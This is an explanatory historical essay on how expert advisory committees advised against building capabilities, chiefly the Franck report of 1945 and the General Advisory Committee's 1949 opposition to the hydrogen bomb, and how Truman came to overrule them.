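# When expert advisory bodies recommend forgoing a capability, and why they are overruled

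## Advisory bodies and what it means to advise against a capability

Since the Second World War, governments have regularly asked scientists and engineers for advice on new weapons and other large technical projects. An advisory body is a group of experts that a government appoints to advise it but gives no power to decide. Governments usually ask these experts how to build something, or how fast it can be built. Occasionally the experts answer that the government should not build it at all, even though it appears achievable. A government that takes this advice forgoes a capability, meaning that it chooses not to develop, test or deploy something within its reach. A decision-maker who rejects the advice overrules the advisers.

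In the best-known case, a committee of American scientists advised in October 1949 against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Similar disputes arose over Britain's atomic bomb, missile defence, the supersonic airliner and missiles with several warheads, and in 2025 and 2026 over the most capable AI systems. The advisers prevailed in the 1969 dispute over biological weapons.

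### Committees that advise and officials who decide

The American nuclear committees grew out of the wartime bomb project. In May 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, with Truman's approval, set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb and on atomic policy after the war. It was called "interim" because it was to last only until a more formal organisation existed (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Interim Committee*, 2014).

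The U.S. Congress created that organisation a year later. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the nuclear programme under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of five members and attached a General Advisory Committee (GAC) of nine. The President appointed both, but on different terms. Commissioners needed the Senate's consent, earned at least $15,000 a year and could hold no other job. GAC members were outsiders who came to Washington for a few days at a time. They served six-year terms, chose their own chairman, met at least four times a year and received $50 for each day they worked.

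Congress also created a Military Liaison Committee of War and Navy Department representatives. If this committee objected to the AEC's actions, it could appeal to the service secretaries, and either secretary could take the matter to the President. The GAC had no such route. Its legal task was to advise the AEC on "scientific and technical matters", which did not obviously include whether a country should want a weapon. In practice, its members had a good deal of latitude. Buckley, Conant and colleagues (1952) pointed out in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* that the law did not specify how they should get their information or choose their subjects.

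Secrecy rules controlled advisers' access to information and limited how they could use it. Before the AEC employed anyone, the Federal Bureau of Investigation had to report on the person's character, associations and loyalty. Advisers who passed knew things that almost no one outside the government knew, but they could not argue their case in public because the information was secret. Disclosing weapons data could bring twenty years in prison, or death if the intent was to injure the United States. The government could also reconsider an adviser's access. In December 1953 the AEC questioned whether J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had chaired the GAC, could safely remain a consultant. *Oppenheimer Replies* (Oppenheimer, 1954) is his response to that charge.

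Other committees followed, so a president who dislikes one technical opinion can usually find another. Truman had a Science Advisory Committee by April 1951, when he wrote to its chairman, Oliver Buckley, who also sat on the GAC, of the reliance the government "properly places" on research (Truman (1951), in *Letter to the Chairman, Science Advisory Committee*). From 1957 the White House had the President's Science Advisory Committee, and the Pentagon had its own advisers. The 1974 book *Advice and Dissent* counts 24 members on the Defense Science Board, mainly from defence-related industries, and a separate committee for each armed service.

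None of these bodies can compel anyone to follow its advice. *Establishment and purpose of advisory committees*, a section of the U.S. Code, currently requires that such committees serve "solely for advisory functions" unless a statute or the President provides otherwise, and that the President or a federal officer make the decision. The rationale is that voters can remove a president, while expert advisers are unelected. Since 1972 the law has also required the President to tell Congress, within a year of a presidential committee's public report, what he proposes to do about it or why he will do nothing. This duty covers only public reports, so it would not have applied to the secret nuclear advice of the 1940s even if it had existed then.

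### Four things one can advise against

"Don't do it" can refer to quite different acts, and much confusion about these cases comes from running them together.

- Do not research it. Scientists leave alone the experiments and calculations that would show whether the thing can work.
- Do not build it. Research may go on, but nobody develops and manufactures a working article.
- Do not test or deploy it. Engineers may have a design or even a finished device, but nobody sets it off and the armed forces do not receive it.
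- Do not use it. The weapon stays in the arsenal. The United States treated poison gas this way in the Second World War, holding large stocks that it did not use.

A person can consistently accept one of these steps and reject the rest. Who controls each step also matters. Under the 1946 act, the AEC could do weapons research on its own authority. It could produce bombs only with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and only the President could order it to deliver them to the armed forces. So the AEC could settle much of an argument about research by itself, but an argument about production had to involve the President from the start. In practice the steps overlap, because research done only to find out whether a weapon is possible also yields a good part of what a builder needs.

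Advice to forgo a capability also differs in whether it depends on rivals' behavior. Unilateral restraint means forgoing the capability whatever rivals do. Conditional restraint means forgoing it for as long as rivals are seen to do the same, so it depends on verification, a way for each party to tell whether the others are keeping the agreement. Unilateral restraint doesn't require verification, but it is directly open to the rival-first argument that one must build the capability because a rival may otherwise have it first, or alone.

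### Fission, fusion and the size of an explosion

The first atomic bombs worked by fission. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how a neutron splits an atomic nucleus into smaller parts, releasing some of its energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei, so the reaction multiplies. The bombs used either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which reactors produce. The designer has to keep the material from reacting until the moment of firing. One wartime design shot one piece of uranium at another, as in a gun, and the other used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium.

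A fusion bomb, or hydrogen bomb, gets much of its energy by joining the nuclei of heavy forms of hydrogen, rather than by splitting nuclei as a fission bomb does. Hydrogen nuclei repel each other and fuse only at temperatures of tens of millions of degrees, so a practical weapon needs a fission bomb as its trigger. Fusion became a political question because of the size of the explosions it made possible. Too much uranium or plutonium in one place begins to react by itself, which limits how much a designer can pack into a fission bomb. Fusion fuel has no such threshold, so adding more of it makes the explosion larger. In the 1940s, a hydrogen bomb of very large, in principle unlimited, yield was called "the Super".

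A bomb's yield is the energy its explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, gives about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb and 21 for the Nagasaki bomb. A one-megaton bomb would therefore release about 67 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, but the area damaged by its blast would be only about 16 times as large, because the radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought in April 1945 that fission bombs might "ultimately" reach 100 kilotons (Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*).

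### June 1945: the Franck committee and the Scientific Panel

Scientists tried to restrict nuclear knowledge before the atomic bomb existed. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had conceived of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade colleagues in America and France to keep their results secret. He did not ask them to stop their research. By Ord's account, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France decided to publish anyway, in March and April, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after the second article. Szilard's plan needed everyone to take part, so the French team's refusal ended it.

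Six years later Szilard was at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, the part of the bomb project that had designed the plutonium reactors. On 2 June 1945 its director, Arthur Compton, briefed the staff on the findings of the Interim Committee, which had just concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The briefing set off "a flurry of activity", according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Seven Chicago scientists under James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, wrote an unsolicited reply in little more than a week.

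*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the American nuclear monopoly could not last. The basic science was common knowledge, Soviet physicists could retrace the American steps within a few years, and a country covering a fifth of the world's land would surely find uranium. A larger stockpile would not make the United States safe either, because a rival who feared being outnumbered would be tempted to strike first, and American people and industry were crowded into a few cities. Without an international agreement, the only protection the committee could think of was to disperse their people and industry across the country, which it admitted would involve "staggering difficulties".

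In the Franck Report's view, safety from atomic weapons therefore depended on an international agreement, which required trust. A nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it on a city would find it hard to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. The report proposed instead to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. America could then offer to renounce the weapon's use and join other countries in supervising it. It might still use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

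The committee advised restraint conditionally and took verification seriously. "No paper agreement can be sufficient," its members wrote. They suggested that resident agents of an international board ration uranium ore, or that inspectors track every pound mined.

The Franck committee also considered what to do if an agreement was unlikely. It reasoned that even a demonstration might then be a mistake, because it would start the arms race early. It would be better to keep the bomb secret, continue developing it and lengthen the lead, with a "really substantial" stockpile perhaps five or six years off. The committee therefore advised against one way of using atomic bombs and, if an agreement was unlikely, against revealing them at all, but it never advised against researching or building them.

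The committee forecast well when it said other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The committee's argument for the pessimistic case looks weaker, because it assumed that rivals would have to proceed by guesswork, and Ord describes the "dramatic success" of Soviet spying on the American and British programmes. On the hope of agreement, von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, sympathise with the proposal but doubt that it would have prevented the arms race, given Stalin's paranoia.

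The official advisers on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, the physicists Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton, took a different line. Their two-page report of 16 June, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), first recommended telling Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, about the bomb before using it. They acknowledged that their fellow scientists disagreed about its first use, but sided with those who stressed saving American lives. They could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They closed by disclaiming any special competence in political, social or military problems, although they had just made a judgement on all three.

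Von Hippel and Yoshida object that the Panel changed the question. Franck proposed a demonstration for the Allies to prepare the way for arms control, while the Panel considered one that would make Japan surrender. The criticism is largely fair, though the Panel did not ignore the future entirely. It said in half a sentence, without supporting argument, that it was closer to those who believed military use would improve international prospects.

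The physics left some room for doubt on the Panel's question. Von Hippel and Yoshida consider a night explosion over Tokyo Bay. The fireball would have peaked in brightness after about a second and a half and faded to a tenth of that by about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and nothing would have remained to inspect. A bomb on forested mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have left burned and flattened trees across a circle three kilometres wide. They say only that this would "possibly" have moved the Japanese government as much as Hiroshima did.

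Franck took his report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. Compton attached a note complaining that it left out the lives the bomb would probably save and the warning its use would give the world about future wars. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in *The Franck Report* (2017), considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, while von Hippel and Yoshida write that he responded to it by asking for the Panel's view. He was at least sent its main arguments, since Burr's collection includes a memorandum of 26 June in which his assistant George Harrison summarised them for him. But on 21 June the Interim Committee had already reaffirmed that the bomb should be used on Japan at the "earliest opportunity". It also recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the project at the coming Allied conference, which partly matched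 the Panel's first point.

Two further protests achieved no more. Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy, argued on 27 June for warning Japan first. In July Szilard circulated a petition that about 68 project scientists signed, but Truman never saw it. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck report, later recalled feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

Rabinowitch obtained the report's release in 1946, but project officials first cut or altered several passages, some of them purely political (Wellerstein, 2012, *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*). They changed a reference to a weapon "a million times" more destructive than the rocket bomb to "a thousand". Wellerstein thinks they probably did so because a million hinted at the hydrogen bomb. They also inked out a sentence expressing the fear that other nations might come to see America as "a nascent Germany",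 which Wellerstein later deciphered with slight doubt about one word.

Strictly speaking, Truman did not overrule the Franck committee, since there is no sign that its advice reached him. Scientists who organise themselves, as Franck and his colleagues did, can choose their own question but have no assured reader, whereas a body commissioned by a government, like the Panel, has a reader who also sets its question. Official committees of scientists do not reliably advise restraint. Oppenheimer and Fermi saw no acceptable alternative to using the atomic bomb in 1945, but both were on the GAC when it opposed the Super four years later. For that decision and each of the others, the questions are what the advisers recommended and on what grounds, who overruled them and why, and what resulted.

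## What the General Advisory Committee advised in October 1949

### The Soviet test and the Commission's question

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history, the U.S. Air Force caught the debris on air filters across the northern hemisphere. By 19 September a panel that included Oppenheimer had no doubt about where the debris had come from, and Truman told the public four days later.

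The armed services had not expected a Soviet bomb so soon. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Navy had predicted one by 1965, the Army by 1960 and the Air Force by 1952. In 1945, most American atomic scientists had more accurately estimated four or five years, but the physicist York (1975) recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that officials had either forgotten this estimate or never known it.

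Some physicists wanted to respond by building the Super. Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea since 1942, telephoned Oppenheimer to ask what he should do, and Oppenheimer told him to keep his shirt on. In early October Ernest Lawrence, who had sat with Oppenheimer on the Scientific Panel of 1945, and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez travelled to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and then to Washington. They argued for the Super and for a reactor to make some of its fuel. The AEC called the GAC to a special meeting on the last weekend of October.

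Sumner Pike, the AEC's acting chairman, asked the GAC in writing what the AEC should stop doing and what more it should do for the common defence. On the Super, he asked whether the country would use such a weapon if it had one, and what it would be worth compared with fission bombs. Whether the country would use it is hardly a technical question. A lawyer later pressed Oppenheimer on whether the GAC should give political advice, but this time the AEC had asked for it.

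Eight of the nine members attended, and Oppenheimer chaired the meeting. The other seven were James Conant, a chemist and president of Harvard who had helped direct wartime research; Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics; Lee DuBridge, head of the California Institute of Technology; Oliver Buckley, head of Bell Telephone Laboratories; Cyril Smith, a metallurgist; and Hartley Rowe, an engineer. They heard from George Kennan, the State Department's expert on the Soviet Union, from physicists, and from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the Super's main advantage would be psychological. The AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, had doubted that a long weekend would be enough and had suggested a panel that could study the matter for several weeks, but the committee finished its drafts by three o'clock on Sunday 30 October.

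The ninth member, the Berkeley chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden but had written to Oppenheimer on 14 October. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints the letter from the record of the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance. Seaborg deplored the prospect of a "tremendous effort" on the Super but could not conclude that the country should refrain. He wrote that he would have to hear some good arguments before he could find "sufficient courage to recommend not going toward such a program."

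Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* overstates Seaborg's support for the thermonuclear programme. It quotes him as wanting the GAC to "heartily endorse" the programme, but in his letter those words refer to Lawrence's proposed reactor, which Seaborg thought worth having even if it never served its original purpose.

Oppenheimer had the letter by 21 October, when he told Conant that Seaborg's general views were available in writing. In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) mentioned only that Seaborg was in Europe. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he would normally have read such a letter aloud but could not remember doing so, and Hewlett and Duncan could not determine whether he had. The committee's "unanimous" opinions are therefore those of eight of its nine members, and Seaborg, the ninth, was leaning toward the opposite view on the largest question.

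### The hydrogen bomb as physicists understood it

The Super's main fuel would be deuterium, the form of hydrogen with one neutron in its nucleus, which occurs naturally in water. Deuterium was attractive because it was cheap. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) puts its cost at cents per gram, compared with hundreds of dollars for fissionable material.

By February 1944, however, physicists at Los Alamos feared that deuterium would lose heat too quickly to reach the hundreds of millions of degrees it needed. Electrons in the hot fuel would pass their energy to particles of light, which would carry it away. The only remedy they saw was to add tritium, the form of hydrogen with two neutrons. Tritium reacts with deuterium about a hundred times as readily as deuterium reacts with itself, but it is so rare in nature that reactors have to make it.

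Under the 1949 plan, therefore, a fission bomb would ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium, which would ignite one end of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, and the cylinder would burn along its length. Teller and Wheeler (1950) reviewed this plan in *Status of Thermonuclear Development*, ten months after the GAC's meeting. They thought enough tritium would certainly start some burning, but they did not know whether the flame would then travel down the cylinder. In 1947 the laboratory had judged this "probable", but new measurements and a revised analysis of the heat losses had since weakened that conclusion.

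The main obstacle was calculation. Physicists had worked through simplified cases such as a sphere, but had no satisfactory way to treat a cylinder that was burning along its length while blowing apart sideways. They were waiting for electronic computers under construction at Princeton and Los Alamos. Even in August 1950, seven months after Truman had ordered the work to continue, Teller and Wheeler wrote that it was impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was "feasible or economically sensible." The design that eventually worked dates from 1951.

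Making tritium also meant making less plutonium, because the two competed for neutrons. A reactor makes an atom of tritium when lithium absorbs a neutron, and an atom of plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs one. A tritium atom has a mass of 3 units and a plutonium atom has a mass of 239, so a kilogram of tritium contains about 80 times as many atoms as a kilogram of plutonium. A reactor therefore gives up about 80 kilograms of plutonium for each kilogram of tritium it makes, a figure Teller and Wheeler also give. At 6 kilograms per bomb, roughly what the Nagasaki bomb contained, that is enough plutonium for about 13 atomic bombs.

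The United States had only 56 atomic bombs in January 1949, so this was a serious sacrifice. Its size depended on how much tritium each Super needed, which nobody knew. If 100 grams were enough, each Super would mean giving up little more than one atomic bomb's worth of plutonium. Teller and Wheeler hoped for an amount of that order and wrote that the tritium might not cost many times more than the nuclear material in an ordinary fission weapon.

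### More atomic bombs and a tritium reactor

Part I of the committee's report lists ways to expand the nuclear programme. The members were not satisfied with how much uranium-235 and plutonium the country was producing. They asked the AEC to give high priority to studying better use of low-grade ores and new reactors and separation plants, and not to dismiss a project merely because it was expensive. They also wanted more effort on tactical weapons (bombs for use against armed forces on or near a battlefield) and closer work on fitting the bombs to the craft that would carry them.

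York highlights this part because people have often said that Oppenheimer and Conant opposed nuclear weapons in general. He argues that they opposed only the Super, and that without a reliable international agreement they accepted the country's need for other nuclear weapons and regularly promoted programmes to make them more varied and numerous.

They did not oppose all uses of fusion either. They "strongly" favoured the booster, a fission bomb with a small amount of deuterium and tritium inside it. The fission explosion makes this hydrogen fuse, releasing fast neutrons that split more of the uranium or plutonium before the bomb blows itself apart. This makes the fission bomb more efficient but does not allow it to be made unlimited in size. Engineers were due to test the principle at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll, in 1951, and the GAC's support depended on the result.

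The booster needed tritium, so the committee recommended a prompt start on a reactor with neutrons to spare. The same reactor could supply a Super. The members saw the problem and tried to address it with a statement of intent. The majority wanted the AEC and its contractors to understand that the reactor was "not intended as a step in the super program." But the reactor could still serve that program if the policy later changed, so by approving it and the booster test, the committee was helping to shorten the path to a weapon it hoped nobody would build.

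### The technical judgement and the area of destruction

In Part II the members wrote that, to build a Super, the AEC would have to make the tritium, reduce the "very great uncertainties" in the theory, engineer a design and then test whether a fission bomb would ignite the mixture. They stressed that only an explosion, not a laboratory experiment, could show convincingly whether a given design worked, and that it might take many explosions to find a workable design or to establish that none existed.

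They nevertheless thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years." Oppenheimer and his colleagues were later accused of exaggerating the technical difficulties to disguise a moral objection. York replies that, given what anyone knew in 1949, the forecast could hardly have been more positive. He seems right, since Teller and Wheeler were still unsure in August 1950. The majority sounded more doubtful in their annex, where they wrote that it was "by no means certain" that anyone could develop the weapon at all, but that is consistent with a better-than-even chance.

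If the ignition problem could be solved, the members saw no upper limit to the bomb's power except the weight a vehicle could carry. An aircraft might deliver a bomb with some hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing ones, and a ship or submarine could deliver a weapon without any such limit.

The majority estimated that a hydrogen bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs and damage 20 to 100 times the area. Area grows more slowly than energy because blast radius grows as the cube root of yield, so area grows as yield to the power 2/3. By this rule, a bomb with 100 times the yield would damage about 22 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the yield would damage 100 times the area, close to the majority's figures. A 10-megaton bomb, with 500 times the yield of a 20-kiloton bomb, would devastate about 63 times the area.

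One large bomb uses explosive energy inefficiently. Five hundred separate 20-kiloton bombs would release the same total energy as one 10-megaton bomb and could devastate about eight times as much ground. The large bomb's advantage is that one aircraft can deliver it. The committee expected the radioactive products, unlike the area destroyed by blast, to grow in direct proportion to the deuterium burned. A Super with 500 times the energy of a 20-kiloton bomb would thus wreck 63 times the area by blast but produce hundreds of times the contamination, unless its designers found a way to reduce it.

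### The recommendation and the two annexes

The recommendation is in Part III. All eight members hoped to avoid the development of these weapons "by one means or another" and were reluctant to see the United States take the initiative. They agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong "at the present moment".

In 1954 Oppenheimer said he understood such an effort, which he called a crash programme, to mean that the government would build plants, buy equipment and commit itself to making the bomb whatever further study showed. He did not object to research. Nine days before the report, he had written to Conant that it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", although he was not sure that "the miserable thing" would work or that anything but an ox cart could carry it to a target.

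The committee thus advised forgoing development and testing while theoretical work continued, but its own account of the physics made that distinction hard to keep. If only an explosion could show whether a Super worked, a country that refused to test one could never finish exploring it. The members acknowledged this by asking the government to explain publicly that nobody could explore the weapon without developing it and "proof-firing it". They wanted to declassify enough for such a statement, including the scale of the destruction and the use of deuterium, but not the method of ignition or the role of tritium.

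The committee's members disagreed about how binding the commitment should be, and set out their positions in two annexes. Conant wrote the majority annex, and Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Buckley, Rowe and Smith signed it with him. They favoured unilateral restraint, which Part III calls an "unqualified commitment". Their central sentence is "We believe a super bomb should never be produced."

At the 1954 hearing, Oppenheimer read the word "never" more loosely. He said that he had not written it, that he had meant the world would be better without hydrogen bombs, and that the GAC had told the AEC in later discussion that its opposition could not be permanent. If the enemy "was up to something", he said, the committee could not prevent production. This is hard to reconcile with the annex, whose signers considered Soviet success and still advised against the bomb. Galison and Bernstein read the text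 literally and describe Oppenheimer and Conant as opposing the Super in 1949 even if the Soviet Union built one. One phrase in the annex does support his looser reading. Its signers thought mankind would be better off without a demonstration that the weapon was feasible "until the present climate of world opinion changes."

In their minority annex, Fermi and Rabi used stronger moral language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." They wanted the President to tell the world that it was wrong "on fundamental ethical principles" to begin developing it, and at the same time to invite other nations to join a "solemn pledge" not to develop or build such weapons.

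They did not write what should happen if the Soviet Union refused. Part III describes their position as conditional on the Soviet response, and Hewlett and Duncan presume that they would have reluctantly favoured development after a refusal. These two members condemned the weapon most absolutely, but they also left more room to build it than the others did. Their position is consistent, since one can think a weapon evil and still think it worse for only a rival to have it.

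The pledge needed no inspectors. Fermi and Rabi thought it "highly probable" that available physical means could detect another power's progress once it reached the stage of a test. The Air Force had just detected a much smaller Soviet explosion. Part II also supported their argument, because if nobody could trust a Super without testing it, a country that broke the pledge would have to run a test that others could detect. But monitoring for tests gives a late warning. It would not detect calculations, tritium production or a design ready to fire, so a country that kept the pledge might be years behind by the time it learned that another had broken it.

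### The grounds for the advice

Hewlett and Duncan write that the committee refused to endorse the Super "mostly for technical reasons", and the members wrote that their reasons came "in large part from the technical nature of the super". But in the Atomic Energy Commission's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), a declassified transcript of his testimony, Oppenheimer said the committee had not based its recommendation on lack of feasibility: "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made." The two accounts are consistent if "technical nature" includes the bomb's unlimited size and the need to test it, as it does in Part II of the committee's report. Technical doubt made the advice easier to give, but the report supports Oppenheimer's account of the main reason.

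The moral argument rested on the Super's explosive power. All eight members wrote that nobody could use it solely against military installations, so its use would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. The majority feared it might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi wrote that its use could not be justified on any ethical ground that gives a human being "a certain individuality and dignity", even a resident of an enemy country.

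One objection to the committee's moral case is that Oppenheimer and Fermi had accepted the atomic bombing of Japanese cities in 1945. By York's account, the Super's advocates saw no moral difference between developing it and developing any other weapon. The committee thought there was a difference because no military target was large enough to need a Super. This argument also depended on an economic judgement. The members admitted that designers could make smaller hydrogen bombs if the ignition worked, but saw "no chance" that these would be an economical alternative to fission weapons. If they were wrong, much of the moral case would apply only to the largest hydrogen bombs.

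Their views had also been less steady than the language of the annexes suggests, and Galison and Bernstein trace several reversals. In June 1945 the Scientific Panel, which included Oppenheimer and Fermi, recommended research on thermonuclear reactions as one of the most important subjects for study. Both men turned against the Super on moral grounds later that year, then supported work on it again from 1947 until the autumn of 1949. Oppenheimer told the 1954 hearing that the earlier work had been exploration, and that his convictions hardened when he saw that "we would tend to use any weapon we had." He had been able to postpone a choice while the programme was small and theoretical, but the proposal to build the bomb at top priority forced him to make one.

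The committee doubted that the Super would add much militarily. The members could not tell whether it would damage more or less area per dollar than fission bombs, and few targets were big enough to make use of it. When a lawyer asked Oppenheimer in 1954 whether he would have supported dropping one on Hiroshima, he answered that it would have made no sense because the target was too small. He also recalled thinking that a thermonuclear arms race would hurt America more than its rival, since the United States was "infinitely more vulnerable" and much less likely to use such weapons first. In 1945, the Franck committee had made a similar point about crowded American cities.

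The diplomatic argument was about setting an example. The majority saw "a unique opportunity" to place some limits on total war by publicly renouncing the bomb. They also expected that owning it would turn world opinion against the United States. General Bradley, too, attached great importance to the bomb's psychological effect, but he disagreed with them about what that effect would be. Oppenheimer testified that he had thought the Soviet atomic programme largely imitative. He expected Soviet leaders to have a much stronger incentive to develop the Super if they knew that the Americans were working on it and had succeeded. He thought American restraint would make a Soviet attempt less likely, though it would not guarantee Soviet restraint.

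### "The Russians may succeed"

The majority did not accept that a possible Soviet Super was a reason to build an American one. They wrote that an American programme "will not prove a deterrent" to the Soviets. If the Soviet Union used the weapon, they argued, the United States could retaliate with its "large stock of atomic bombs", which would be "comparably effective" to using a Super. Fermi and Rabi also relied on this stockpile for retaliation.

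The first sentence is sound but limited. Nobody had explained how an American Super would stop Soviet physicists from working on one of their own. But most people who wanted the bomb wanted it to deter the Soviet Union from using a Super or threatening to, so the argument depends mostly on the second sentence.

The blast calculation offers a rough check on the claim. One 10-megaton bomb devastates as much ground as 63 bombs of 20 kilotons, more than the whole American stockpile of January 1949. By area alone, then, "comparably effective" overstated what atomic bombs could do at that date. But the stockpile was growing, and Part I called for it to grow faster. Area also overstates the difference, because when a bomb devastates hundreds of square miles, most of its effect falls outside any ordinary city. A few dozen atomic bombs on a few dozen cities would be a terrible reprisal, and a government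 that this prospect failed to deter might not be deterred by a larger bomb either.

The majority's reply is weaker on threats. A government that alone possessed the Super might frighten its rivals' allies or bargain more boldly without using it. The majority discussed Soviet use of the weapon and how the world would regard an American one, but not this possibility or how Europeans or Americans would feel if only the Soviet Union had it.

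David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, telephoned Conant the next morning to congratulate him. Lilienthal believed that without Conant's unswerving opposition the committee might have favoured the Super. Oppenheimer told the commissioners that when the GAC met again in early December, no member wished to change the views in the October report. Seaborg attended that meeting but preferred not to give his opinion when his colleagues asked for it.

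## How President Truman came to overrule the committee

### The Commission divides

The GAC's advice went first to the AEC's five commissioners, who had almost always followed the committee on technical questions but this time split three to two. The AEC ordinarily decided for itself whether to develop a new type of weapon, after consulting the Defense Department. In a memorandum of 9 November 1949, published as *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (Lilienthal, 1949), the commissioners wrote that the Super was too destructive for this procedure and that it was their duty to put the problem to Truman.

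Lilienthal, Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super "at this time". Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted Truman to first approach the Soviet Union secretly about controlling all weapons of mass destruction. If that failed or seemed unlikely to succeed soon, they favored developing the Super, provided the Defense Department agreed.

All five accepted the same technical premises. They repeated the GAC's estimate of better-than-even odds of success, thought development would take at least three years and believed they could detect a first Soviet test. They thought Soviet scientists could probably build the bomb in about as long as the Americans would. They also thought a Super programme might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956, compared with making more fission bombs.

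The commissioners disagreed about whether to build the Super. Lilienthal feared that it would reinforce a popular belief in atomic weapons as a cheap and easy route to security. Smyth argued that Truman could reverse a decision not to build it more easily than a decision to build it at full speed, and he wanted an early review if new negotiations failed. Dean replied that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly", might shake the confidence of friends in Western Europe and would have no good effect on the Soviet government.

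### The campaign for the Super

Strauss had started the argument inside the AEC. On 5 October he urged his fellow commissioners to make "a quantum jump" and to commit money and talent, if necessary, on the scale of the wartime bomb project. He also asked them to refer the proposal to the GAC, which then opposed it. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the campaign in a 1982 essay in *The New York Review of Books*. He found that by mid-October Strauss, Teller, Lawrence, Alvarez and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, were encouraging one another and pressing their case in the Pentagon. York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, adds to the group the chemist Wendell Latimer, Robert LeBaron of the Defense Department and William Borden, McMahon's chief aide.

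Strauss could also reach the President through an old friend, Sidney Souers, Truman's senior aide on national security. Souers relayed Truman's encouragement to bring the matter forward quickly. Truman had apparently first heard of the Super only in early October, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, and he complained of being "blitzed".

The opponents lobbied much less. GAC members obeyed an instruction to keep their recommendations completely secret. Rabi later regretted that they had left the lobbying to the other side.

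### The case for building

The advocates made their case in writing during one week of November. McMahon wrote to Truman on the 21st, the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Secretary of Defense on the 23rd, and Strauss to Truman on the 25th.

Their main argument was that a Soviet monopoly would be "intolerable", as the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) put it. McMahon (1949), chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, told Truman that an attacker could drop half a dozen Supers on the largest industrial areas, which would free hundreds of fission bombs for use against air and sea bases. The victim might then have little left to retaliate with. This is a serious reply to the GAC, which had relied on the American stock of atomic bombs to deter or answer a Soviet Super. But it assumes that the attacker also has hundreds of fission bombs, and the Soviet Union had tested its first one less than three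 months earlier.

McMahon also compared areas of destruction. By his count, it would take about 23 fission bombs to match a Super that destroyed 150 square miles and 143 to match one that destroyed 1,000. Based on how blast area grows with yield, the smaller Super would need about 110 times the yield of one fission bomb and the larger about 1,700 times. The AEC expected a Super to have 100 to 1,000 times the yield of a fission bomb, so his first example was near the bottom of that range and his second was well above the top.

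The advocates' strongest arguments were against the idea that the United States could restrain others by example. *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949) predicted that the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation. Strauss also raised a risk that the GAC had not considered. If the United States renounced the bomb and then changed its mind during a crisis, other countries might read the reversal as a declaration of hostile intent. McMahon thought "disarmament by example" suggested appeasement. Even Bundy, who became a friend of Oppenheimer's and thought him closer to right than his enemies, found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for expecting Stalin to reciprocate.

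The Joint Chiefs made a related argument, that a unilateral American decision to forgo the bomb "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere." Teller had made the same argument to Fermi in October 1945, in a letter that Galison and Bernstein quote. If the bomb was possible, he wrote, scientists could only delay it by some years, and any system of international control would be more stable if its designers knew the full extent of the problem. The chiefs also said that defence planners needed to know whether the weapon could work. This was a good argument for research, which the GAC had not opposed. But the GAC had also said that only an explosion could settle the question, so anyone who accepted both points had an argument for building and testing a bomb.

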